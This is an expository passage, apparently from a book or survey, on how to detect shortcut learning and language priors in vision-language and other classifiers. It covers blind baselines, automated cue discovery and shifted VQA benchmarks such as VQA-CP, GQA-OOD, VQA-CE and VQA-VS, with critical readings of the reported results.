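Testers of today's vision-language models usually skip the training step and ask the finished model the benchmark's questions without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical or biological ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The paper's *mirage score* is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The models' mirage scores averaged 70–80%, and scores by benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%.

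These percentages include lucky guesses. VQA-RAD has only yes/no questions in this test, so a model that scores 80% with the images would get a mirage score of about 63% by tossing a coin without them. If $a$ is the accuracy with images, $b$ the accuracy without and $c$ the chance level, a fairer ratio is

$$\frac{b-c}{a-c}.$$

On MedXpertQA-MM, which offers five options, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of 2,000 questions correctly without images (43.9%) and scored 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is 67%. The corrected ratio is lower, at 52%, but still high for a test of medical image reading.

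Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. By their own counts, this doesn't hold for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA. The model answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points.

The wording of the prompt in a blind run also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and higher in five, than when they didn't mention the missing image. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present. The instruction might also just make the model more cautious. Either way, a tester who only asks for guesses may underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

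Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. They based three on the original question or on sub-questions about the picture, and the fourth on the image alone. Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, scored between 39.8% and 74.3% on the original questions and between 10.0% and 42.0% on the fourth kind. When the researchers withheld the images from six of the smaller open models, accuracy on the original questions dropped from 40–69% to 5–9%.

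In Singla and colleagues' blind run, the six open models could answer very few of the original questions from text alone, so losing those answers can't explain a drop of 25 points or more on the new questions. This is evidence against their interpretation of the drop as a sign that models rely on the text, at least for these six. The new questions were harder in other respects, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers to the fourth kind. The prior might still have helped the models interpret a picture they partly understood, but neither comparison isolates that effect.

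A third study shows that a near-chance score without the image doesn't rule out shortcuts in a benchmark. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. The models scored 94–98% with the image and 50–57% without it, where chance is 50%, so the text alone reveals little about the answers. But they still scored 76–81% with 75% of the picture blacked out, and when the researchers blacked out only the object, most models usually still said it was there.

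Some of that is legitimate, since a quarter of a picture can contain the object and a black patch can keep its outline. But it is also consistent with the model relying on the background, as with the cows on grass, and a question-only baseline cannot detect that shortcut.

### Knowledge, guessable options and memory

A model can answer correctly without the image for at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

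A model that answers correctly without seeing the scan may be using other relevant information. Many medical questions include the patient's history, from which a doctor could also make a reasonable guess. Using that information is fine in itself, but it becomes a shortcut if the model keeps to the likely diagnosis when the scan shows another one. Either way, a question that can be answered without the scan is a problem for the benchmark, because it doesn't measure whether the model can read the scan.

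The answer options may also give the answer away, for example if the wrong ones are implausible or the right one is longer. Removing the options is a simple check. Ahmed and colleagues found far fewer correct blind answers on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, although the questions differed. The format may explain much of the difference between the *Mirage* results and those of Singla and colleagues, whose blind scores are too low to include many lucky guesses. A tester can also show a model the options without the question. If the model still beats chance, knowledge of the subject is an unlikely explanation.

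Finally, the model may have seen the test items in training. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmarks, though possibly their style rather than particular answers.

To rule out memorised items, Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model released about nine months before the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions without the images. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the fine-tuned model, since only it had been trained on questions from the same source. But it could not have memorised the test, so the regularities in ReXVQA's questions must be strong. The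 result also shows that testing an existing model without the images can miss cues that a model fine-tuned on the question text finds.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting the questions that models answer correctly without the evidence, a method they call B-Clean. Applying it with three models removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks, but three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49% by chance. The deletion also introduces a new regularity, because the answer that a model prefers from the text alone is now always wrong. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this in 2018, noting that if every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word becomes a sign of the other two classes. They recommend balancing cues across the classes instead.

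### Finding cues nobody has named

Blind baselines measure how much a missing input matters, but they don't identify the cue a model uses in its place. Rule mining, used for the VQA-CE test set, is one way to find that cue. Several newer pipelines use language models to propose candidate cues.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for objects and backgrounds that affect whether a model recognises something. For each target, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 cues, which are things that often appear with it. An object detector then ranks real photographs of hydrants by how clearly each cue is present. The pipeline asks the model under test whether it sees a hydrant in the top-ranked and bottom-ranked photographs, and the difference in accuracy is the gap for that cue. Repeating this with photographs that contain no hydrant shows whether the cue makes the model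 report one.

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 11.2% of pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without. The four other models' recognition rates were 10.5 to 16.0 percentage points higher with the cue than without it.

Hosseini and colleagues aimed for precision rather than completeness, so they don't report the rate of missed cues. Human annotators agreed with the detector about whether a cue was present in 93% of COCO cases and 90% of ImageNet cases, but this agreement doesn't show that the cue causes the error. Hydrants photographed away from streets, for example, may also be smaller or partly hidden, which could explain the errors. The pipeline also reports the largest gap among many candidates, which tends to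 exaggerate its size, although the researchers found that their gaps were larger than a random baseline would produce by chance.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether suspected cues cause a text classifier's predictions. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and writes each suspected cue as a small true-or-false program, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The pipeline keeps cues that are significantly associated with a class in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier overpredicts that class on examples that contain the cue but belong to a different class. For the cues that remain, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated class falls significantly, the pipeline counts the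 cue as one the classifier uses.

On MNLI it selected ten cues, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its associated class by about ten. This is direct evidence that a model may not use a strong cue in the data.

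To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pipeline on film reviews, where the classifier should use words like "wonderful". It flagged none of the five cues it could test on one dataset and none of the eight on another, though with only one model and one training run. They also audited 100 of the rewritten examples and found that 94 had kept their correct label. The method can only find cues that fit into a short program, which excludes topic and style. Because it often removes several cues in one edit, the measured effect may overstate the effect of each cue alone.

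Neither of these pipelines was scored against a known list of learned shortcuts. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) built a short list in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter, then tested each classifier on clips without the second sound. Performance fell significantly for four of the five pairs, most of all for liquid sounds paired with female speech, where recall dropped from 0.847 to 0.579. Only the classifier trained on dogs with clocks had not learned its shortcut.

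Their pipeline finds the moments in a clip that most affect the classifier's decision, silences everything else, and has six audio-language models describe the result. Another language model condenses the descriptions into concepts, and a concept is kept if at least three of the six models support it. The pipeline identified three of the four shortcuts the classifier had learned. It missed the wind behind the birdsong, which it described only as "continuous sound", and it raised no false alarm about clocks.

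For classifiers trained without the added sounds, it named the target sound in all five cases. But for applause it also listed "explosion", apparently because the audio models misclassified the clapping, and "beep", which may have been music cut short. A person would have to listen to the clips before calling either one a shortcut. Four learned shortcuts and one control are too few to give a reliable detection rate or false alarm rate.

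## Building a shifted test from existing data

Once testers know which cue predicts the answers, they can build a shifted test with the least work by rearranging or selecting examples that already have answers. It is hard to break the link between the cue and the answer without also making the questions more difficult. VQA researchers published four such benchmarks between 2018 and 2022: VQA-CP, GQA-OOD, VQA-CE and VQA-VS.

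The models first tested on these tests are years out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but models still rely on priors. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) evaluated five newer vision-language models and found, for example, that a stronger language prior was associated with fewer correct completions in two sizes of Gemma 3.

### Re-splitting by question type and answer

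Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP (for "changing priors") by redrawing the line between training and test examples. They did this for both versions of the VQA dataset, and the figures below are for version 2. The answers to the official test questions are not public, so they merged the training and validation splits and divided the result again:

1. They put all examples with the same question type and the same correct answer into one group. "What colour is the dog?" with the answer "white" joins "What colour is the plate?" with the answer "white". The same question about a black dog goes into a different group.
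2. They go through the groups in turn and put each one into the test split, unless it is already in the training split.
3. After each addition, they list the words in the test groups' question types and answers that the training split still lacks. The unassigned group that covers most of these words goes into training.
4. When the test split holds about a third of the data, all remaining groups go into training.

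The table illustrates this with an invented set of 30 colour questions, giving each group's size and the split it ends up in.

| Question type | white | black | red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the …" | 6 (test) | 5 (training) | 4 (training) |
| "What is the colour of the …" | 6 (training) | 4 (test) | 5 (training) |

The procedure first puts the six white answers to "What colour is the" in the test split. The training split must now include the words "what", "colour", "is", "the" and "white". The white answers to "What is the colour of the" supply all five, so they go into training. Suppose the black answers to "What is the colour of the" come next. They go into the test split, and only "black" is then missing from training. The black answers to "What colour is the" supply it, so they go into training. The test split now has ten questions, a third of the total, so both red groups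 go into training.

If the training and test data had the same proportions, a blind rule that gives the most common answer for each question type would always answer "white" and score 40%. After the re-split, it learns to answer "black" for the first type and "white" for the second, and gets all ten test questions wrong. A model that recognises colours can still get them all right, because all three colours appear in the training data.

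Step 3 keeps the intended rule usable, since a test can't fairly penalize a model for missing answers that never appeared in training. In VQA-CP v2, the training questions contain 99.01% of the distinct content words in the test questions, and the thousand most frequent training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. The images are much the same too, because both splits draw on one pool of about 123,000 photographs, and most of the test images also appear in training with other questions. But the answer frequencies differ. For "what sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test.

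The next table compares percentage accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 and on VQA-CP v2. NMN assembles small networks to match the structure of the question, and SAN uses the question to weight parts of the image. MCB won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

| | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer per question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question-only model | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
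| Same model with the image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

The per-type rule scores 8.76% on VQA-CP instead of the expected zero because annotators sometimes disagreed and the scoring gives some credit for minority answers. The question-only model receives no image, yet it loses exactly as many points as SAN, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model uses the image. SAN's higher score on VQA-CP is better evidence that the image helps it.

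The yes/no questions show the clearest sign of a shortcut. SAN's accuracy on them fell from 68.89% to 38.35% and MCB's from 77.91% to 41.01%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. On "other" questions, MCB fell only from 51.76% to 40.57%. Stronger models followed the same pattern. *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) lists LXMERT, a model pre-trained on about nine million image-text pairs, at 74.16% on VQA v2 and 46.23% on VQA-CP v2. Its yes/no accuracy fell from 89.31% to 42.84%.

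Accuracy falls most on yes/no questions because the procedure moves whole groups. A question type such as "is there a" has only two common answers. If "no" goes into training and "yes" into the test, the training data contain hardly any counterexamples to the rule that the answer is "no". This happened with "is there a" in version 1 of VQA-CP, and every model's accuracy on those questions fell by about 70%. To answer "yes" correctly, a model would have to apply what it learned from other question types.

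This makes VQA-CP a severe test of a training method, but not of an existing model. A model trained on VQA v2 has already seen many of the VQA-CP test questions, so every model must be retrained on the new split. SAN's scores of 52.02% and 24.96% therefore come from two separately trained models, and the difference between them is not strictly a shift gap. It reflects what SAN learns when the training data favour the shortcut more strongly than the original data do, and doesn't measure how much the first SAN model relied on the prior.

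The result at least does not depend on one particular division of the groups. Agrawal and colleagues drew three more splits with different random seeds, and SAN scored between 22.69% and 26.07% across all four. A more serious weakness is that researchers know how the split works. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argues that they can use this knowledge to design methods that score well without making better use of the image.

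### Selecting rare answers

A tester can avoid retraining by keeping the training data unchanged and evaluating the model separately on test questions with unusual answers. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) did this with GQA, a collection of about 1.7 million questions that a program generated from detailed annotations of real photographs. They introduced the result as GQA-OOD, for "out of distribution", in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*

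GQA's annotations group questions by what they ask and the subject they ask about, so questions about the colour of roses and the colour of violets belong to separate groups. VQA-CP groups questions by their first words, so it would put both under "what colour". The finer grouping matters because "red" is expected for a rose but surprising for a violet.

Rare answers only make sense in groups where some answers dominate. Kervadec and colleagues therefore compute the entropy of the answers in each group and divide it by the highest value it could have. If a group has $d$ possible answers and $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$, the *normalised entropy* is

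$$\bar{e} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i}{\log d}.$$

The value of $\bar{e}$ is 1 when all answers are equally frequent and approaches 0 when one answer dominates. The benchmark keeps groups with $\bar{e} < 0.9$. In a group with two answers, the more common one must therefore make up more than about 68%.

Within each remaining group, let $n_i$ be the number of questions with answer $i$ and $\mu$ the average of these numbers. An answer belongs to the tail if

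$$n_i \le \alpha\mu, \qquad \alpha = 1.2,$$

and otherwise to the head. Suppose a group about the colour of roses has these 100 questions:

| Answer | red | pink | white | yellow | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

The entropy is 1.63 bits and the maximum is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, so $\bar{e} \approx 0.70$ and the group stays. The average is 20 questions per answer, which puts the threshold at 24. Only "red" is in the head. "Pink" is in the tail even though a fifth of the roses are pink, so at this setting "tail" means "not dominant" more than "rare". With $\alpha = 0.3$ the threshold would be 6, and only "yellow" and "blue" would be in the tail.

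On the GQA validation split, this procedure kept 3,849 of 36,832 groups, and the kept groups held 51,045 of the 132,062 questions. The final test set is much smaller, with 1,733 head and 1,063 tail questions. The figures below give accuracy on this test set, in per cent. The LSTM is a question-only model, and UpDown is a standard VQA model that represents the image as a set of detected objects.

| | Head | Tail | Difference |
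|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (blind) | 34.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 |
| UpDown | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 7.9 |

Each row describes one trained model, or an average over several training runs for UpDown, so the comparison doesn't mix models that learned from different data. LXMERT's gap in points is not far from the blind LSTM's. Kervadec and colleagues divide the gap by tail accuracy, which separates the two models more clearly, with 45.0% for the LSTM and 15.9% for LXMERT. Because there are so few tail questions, LXMERT's 7.9-point gap has a standard error of nearly 2 points, even if one treats the questions as independent.

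The blind model's 24.0% on the tail also shows that the shift is mild. If every tail answer contradicted the language prior, a model that uses only the prior would score close to zero, as the per-type rule nearly does on VQA-CP. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the test stricter. As Kervadec and colleagues lowered it on the validation set, the accuracy of ordinary VQA models fell to about 30 points below their overall accuracy.

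LXMERT's wrong answers also follow the expected pattern. It gave a head answer to 25% of the tail questions with $\alpha = 1.2$, and to 42% with $\alpha = 0.3$. This could mean that the model falls back on the usual answer when it is unsure, or that it has seen too few blue roses to recognise one, since rare answers come with few training examples.

GQA-OOD has both a shifted validation set and a shifted test set. Kervadec and colleagues included the validation set because VQA-CP lacks one, and most researchers seem to have tuned their methods on VQA-CP's test questions. GQA-OOD's questions fall into neat groups because they are generated, but this also makes their language artificial and limits their vocabulary. GQA's answers cover only 70% of those in VQA v2.

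### Selecting counterexamples to mined rules

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD both target cues in the question, but a shortcut can also combine words in the question with objects in the image. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is almost always "tennis". A model can use this rule without working out what the question means. Question-only models can't use it because they don't receive the image.

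In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training set for rules of this kind. For each example, they listed the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. They then used a data-mining algorithm to look for combinations that occur about eight or more times. Each combination that includes an answer becomes a rule to give that answer whenever the combination's words and objects are present.

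A rule's *support* is the number of examples that match its words and objects, and its *confidence* is the share of those examples for which its answer is right. Dancette and colleagues discarded rules with a confidence below 30%. When several rules had the same conditions, they kept only the one with the highest confidence. They also dropped a rule if a simpler one gave the same answer with higher confidence.

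About 1.12 million rules remained, more than the number of training examples, because many rules overlap. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, roughly 90%, combine the two. The tennis rule has a support of 667 and a confidence of 98.05% in training. On the validation set, it applies to 291 examples and is right for 98.97% of them, leaving about three exceptions. In one exception, a racket is visible, but the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the answer is "soccer".

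VQA-CE (for "counterexamples") consists of validation examples like this one. An example qualifies if at least one rule matches it and every matching rule gives the wrong answer. If only two rules match the soccer question, and they predict "tennis" and "baseball", the question is a counterexample. If a third matching rule predicted "soccer", the question would go into the "easy" set instead, however weak that rule was. Of the 214,354 validation examples, 63,298 are counterexamples and 147,681 are easy. The remaining 3,375 match no rule, and Dancette and colleagues leave them out.

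The table gives accuracy in per cent. ViLBERT is another pre-trained model.

| | Overall | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules, combined by weighted vote | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
| Image-only model | 23.70 | 1.58 | 33.58 |
| Question-only model | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| UpDown | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

The rules score zero on the counterexamples by construction. Their overall score nearly equals that of the question-only network, although most of the rules also need objects from the image. Dancette and colleagues also tested the combined rules on VQA-CP's test set. The rules scored over 22%, compared with 15.95% for the question-only model, so VQA-CP leaves intact some shortcuts that combine words and objects.

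UpDown loses almost 30 points on the counterexamples, but not all of this drop is due to shortcuts. Most yes/no questions end up in the easy set because, with only two possible answers, some rule usually predicts the right one. The counterexamples contain more questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" and need a richer vocabulary. These would be harder even for a model that used no shortcuts.

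Detector errors can also produce false counterexamples. In one case, the detector labeled a scooter as a skateboard, so the example seemed to break a rule about skateboards that did not apply to it. When Dancette and colleagues replaced the detected objects with labels from human annotators, UpDown's score on the counterexamples rose from 33.91% to 37.77%. The drop on counterexamples remains large, so faulty detection can explain only a small part of it.

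The models' agreement with particular rules is more direct evidence. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the image contains a skateboard. It matches 31 validation examples and is wrong on four. UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31, including the four where it is wrong, while the question-only model never gave it. Another rule predicts "surfing" and is wrong on about seven of 55 examples, and both models again gave the rule's answer every time. Dancette and colleagues picked these rules from a huge number for their high agreement with the models, so the agreement on some rules with few matching examples could be coincidence. One rule in the same table matches only three.

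Researchers can run VQA-CE on any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining it. But its test set is the VQA v2 validation set, so developers who tuned a model on that set have already tuned it partly on the counterexamples.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes building cleaner benchmarks with a trained predictor instead of mined rules. The designer divides a benchmark's questions into several parts, trains a model without images on all parts but one, and has it answer the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score for how predictable its answer is. The designer then removes the most predictable questions and repeats the process, because the remaining questions may have regularities of their own.

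The predictor learns patterns specific to the benchmark, whereas B-Clean deletes whatever questions existing models answer blindly. The paper also compares each pruning method with random removal of the same number of questions, which gives some protection against mistaking lucky guesses for shortcuts. On MMMU, whose questions don't follow templates, pruning worked no differently from random removal.

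### Nine cues at once

A model can stop using one cue and switch to another, which would look like progress on a test for the first cue alone. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts"), which has nine shifted tests, each for a different kind of cue.

They merged the VQA v2 training and validation data and randomly split them into 461,124 training, 32,723 validation and 164,264 test examples, so the full test set is in-distribution. They then made nine copies of the test set and applied the method of Kervadec and colleagues to each, keeping the thresholds of 0.9 and 1.2 but grouping the questions differently.

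Grouping by question type is simple because VQA v2 already labels 65 types. To group by keyword, Si and colleagues represent the rest of each question with the word that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the correct answer, the same measure Gururangan and colleagues used to find telltale words in hypotheses. They choose a key object from the image in the same way. The remaining cues are pairs and combinations of these. For a question about the colour of a vase, the question type might be "what colour", the keyword "vase" and the key object a potted plant.

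The table gives the size of each shifted test and two models' accuracy in per cent. On the in-distribution test, UpDown scored 65.20% and LXMERT 72.21%.

| Cue used for grouping | Questions | UpDown | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 23,816 | 32.43 | 36.46 |
| Keyword | 27,730 | 45.10 | 51.95 |
| Keyword pair | 14,358 | 56.06 | 64.17 |
| Question type + keyword | 17,630 | 55.29 | 63.22 |
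| Key object | 38,423 | 33.39 | 37.69 |
| Key object pair | 42,806 | 41.31 | 46.40 |
| Question type + key object | 27,484 | 46.45 | 53.54 |
| Keyword + key object | 17,447 | 54.29 | 62.46 |
| Question type + keyword + key object | 9,249 | 56.92 | 67.44 |
| Mean of the nine tests | | 46.80 | 53.70 |

Both models do worse on every shifted test than on the in-distribution one. These differences are true shift gaps because each model's training is the same for all ten tests. For UpDown, the gaps range from 8.3 points for the most specific cue to 32.8 for the question type. LXMERT does better than UpDown on all nine shifted tests, but its largest gap is bigger, at 35.8 points.

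The tests share many questions, so the data don't fully support Si and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned all nine shortcuts. Of the examples in the question-type test, 79% are also in the key-object test, so a model that relied only on question types would do badly on both. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the cues depend on one another, and that they cannot fully exclude the influence of other cues when they examine one. They also admit that their automatic choice of keywords and objects makes errors that human annotators would avoid.

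The choice of keyword depends on the correct answer, which the model being tested doesn't have, so a useful counterexample can be classed as a head example. Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana on the grass?" and the answer is "green". "Green" is more strongly associated with "grass" than with "banana", so the example joins the "grass" group. It counts as a head example because "green" is a frequent answer in that group, even though it is the kind of counterexample needed to test whether a model assumes that bananas are yellow.

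Differences between the nine scores are also hard to interpret. Si and colleagues found that models did better on a shifted test when the training data for that cue were more balanced. Models may rely less on weaker cues, but balance also makes the test easier whether or not a model uses the cue, because tail answers are then nearly as common as head answers and the model has more examples to learn them from.

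Another experiment varied the share of head examples in UpDown's training data without changing the total number of examples. As the share rose, accuracy on the tail fell sharply for every cue, while accuracy on the head stopped improving noticeably once head examples made up about 30% of the data. Like adjusting the rates in the pneumonia cohorts, this shows how the model responds when the strength of the cue changes. The test is less clean, however, because each added head example replaces a tail example, so the model also has fewer chances to learn rare answers.

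VQA-CP shifts the same cue as the question-type test of VQA-VS. Si and colleagues found that UpDown scored 41.57% on VQA-CP v2 but only 32.43% on the question-type test, even though the VQA-VS training data had not been changed to favour the shortcut. This is probably because the two tests use different answers. VQA-CP can move a very common answer such as "yes" or "red" into the test, and the model may have learned that answer from other question types. The VQA-VS test uses answers that are uncommon for their question type, and many of these are probably uncommon for other question types too. A lower score on a shifted test therefore does not prove that the test exposes the shortcut better.

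Si and colleagues disagree with Kervadec and colleagues about validation and provide only an in-distribution validation set, arguing that developers in the real world don't know in advance how the data will shift. The choice of validation data made little difference for UpDown. Its mean score on the shifted tests was 46.80% when they chose the model version with ordinary validation data, 46.96% with shifted validation data, and 47.08% with the shifted tests themselves. The choice can matter more for a debiasing method, because developers may adjust its settings to a particular shift.

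*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) extends testing under several shifts to vision-language models fine-tuned for VQA. It sorts shifts by whether they affect the image, the question or their combination, and measures the size of each. It also finds that fine-tuning increases the influence of question shifts on the model's joint representation of question and image.

### Choosing a construction

For a finished model trained on VQA v2, only VQA-CE works without further training. VQA-VS requires one new training run, and the resulting model can be evaluated on both the ordinary test and all the shifted ones. VQA-CP needs a separate run for the shifted test, and is most useful for studying what a training method does when the data strongly favour a known shortcut. GQA-OOD suits models trained on GQA and has the most precise question groups, but the others better reflect how people actually ask questions.

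| Test | Retraining | Validation set | Cue covered | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP (2018) | Yes, on the new training split | None | Question type | Human questions, but an artificial change in answer frequencies |
| GQA-OOD (2020) | None for models trained on GQA | Shifted | Question type together with its subject | Natural imbalances, but machine-generated questions |
| VQA-CE (2021) | None for models trained on VQA v2 | None of its own | Combinations of words and detected objects | Human questions and natural exceptions, with some detector errors |
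| VQA-VS (2022) | Once, on its own training split | In-distribution | Nine overlapping cues from question and image | Human questions and natural imbalances, with automatically chosen cues |

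## Testing models whose training data cannot be re-split

VQA-CP, VQA-CE and VQA-VS all depend on access to the training data, either to divide it again or to search it for rules. Outsiders usually can't inspect the vast collection of web text and images used to train a current vision-language model, so they can't count how often "yellow" follows a question about bananas or be sure that any public photograph was held out of training.

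A tester can still make a safe guess about the prior. A model trained on the web has almost certainly learned that chickens have two legs and that the Adidas logo has three stripes. The tester can confirm this with an ordinary picture, then show the model a second picture in which the familiar answer is wrong. The second picture may be a natural counterexample or a *counterfactual input*, which the tester makes by editing a picture so that the right answer changes but the spurious cue stays.

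### Two images for every question

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, collected natural counterexamples to build VQA v2. A crowdworker saw 24 pictures similar to the original, along with the question and its original answer, and had to pick a picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture, and their most common answer counted as correct. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had earlier paired yes/no questions with clip-art scenes, which are much easier to alter than photographs.

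A deterministic model that ignores the image gives the same answer $f(Q)$ for both pictures. The right answers $A$ and $A'$ differ, so the model gets at least one of them wrong. It can therefore answer at most half of the items correctly, and its *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs with both answers right, is zero.

This holds only if the model doesn't sample its answers. A blind model that gives $A$ with probability $r$ and $A'$ with probability $r'$ gets both right with probability $rr'$, which can be as high as 1/4. Testers should turn sampling off or account for these chance successes.

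Pair accuracy is the better score because ordinary accuracy can't separate very different models. If $a$ is the accuracy on single items and $P$ is the pair accuracy, then

$$2a - 1 \le P \le a.$$

At $a = 50\%$, $P$ can be anything from 0 to 50%. A model can score 50% on single items by always following the prior ($P = 0$), or by getting both items right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the rest ($P = 50\%$).

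Goyal and colleagues report pair results for HieCoAtt, a VQA model of the time. When trained on the older, unbalanced data, it scored 50.31% on the balanced validation questions but got only 13.5% of the pairs right. It gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs. When trained on balanced data, it got 17.7% of the pairs right and gave the same answer to both pictures in 49.4%.

Identical answers don't prove that a model ignored the pictures. The researchers chose the 24 similar pictures using features from VGGNet, an image classifier, and HieCoAtt also received its images as VGGNet features. Two pictures with similar VGGNet features are hard for this model to tell apart even if it makes full use of those features.

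The pairs are also faulty for about 9% of the questions, because the second group of workers gave the new picture the same answer as the old one. A blind model can get both answers right in these pairs. *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018) uses a stricter subset, Balanced Pairs, in which the two answers differ and both have full agreement scores.

A bigger problem is that workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions. One typical reason was that the answer rarely varies, as when they had to find a banana that wasn't yellow. Natural counterexamples are therefore hardest to find where the prior is strongest. VQA v2 has also been public for years, so a current model may have trained on it. Newly edited pictures avoid both problems.

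### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made pictures of 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. An image generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, drew each animal normally and then added a leg. The researchers discarded pictures in which the extra leg was unclear and saved the rest at three resolutions (384, 768 and 1,152 pixels on the longer side), which gave 273 images of 91 different animals.

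Six other tasks used the same idea. The researchers put altered logos on cars and shoes, added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, removed or replaced a piece in the starting position of chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess), and changed the number of rows or columns on game boards. They also changed optical illusions so that the well-known answer was wrong, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

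The counting tasks used two neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Some earlier benchmarks put a false or leading claim in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the picture or the wording had misled the model.

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They correctly answered every question about a set of 66 unedited pictures. The table shows their average results on the test images, in per cent. The last column is the share of errors that match the familiar answer, calculated from the previous two columns.

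| Task | Images | Accuracy | Familiar answers, of all answers | Familiar answers, of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | 2.12 | 94.14 | 96 |
| Logos | 207 | 6.13 | 92.99 | 99 |
| Flags | 120 | 9.25 | 88.92 | 98 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 144 | 26.25 | 67.92 | 92 |
| Game boards | 84 | 2.26 | 93.45 | 96 |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.87 | 49.05 | – |
| Patterned grids | 168 | 22.44 | 43.45 | 56 |
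| Mean of the seven tasks | | 17.05 | 75.70 | |

The mean of 17.05% slightly overstates the models' performance, because half of the illusions were unmodified and the familiar answer was right for them. Accuracy on the modified illusions alone was 23.74%, and using that figure would lower the overall mean to about 13%. The illusion questions were yes/no, so guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 92.17% on the original illusions and 5.05% on the modified ones, which is the pattern memorised answers would produce. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, scoring 65.91% on the modified illusions and 42.68% on the originals.

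The researchers invented the patterns in the grids, so the "familiar" answer comes from the neighbouring cells, not from the training data. The grids therefore don't test whether a model relies on dataset priors.

Prompting the models to look more carefully hardly helped. Telling them to set prior knowledge aside and rely on the image raised mean accuracy to 18.92%, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%. Asking them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals from 2.12% to 2.80%. When shown the normal and edited animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" in only 11.76% of cases.

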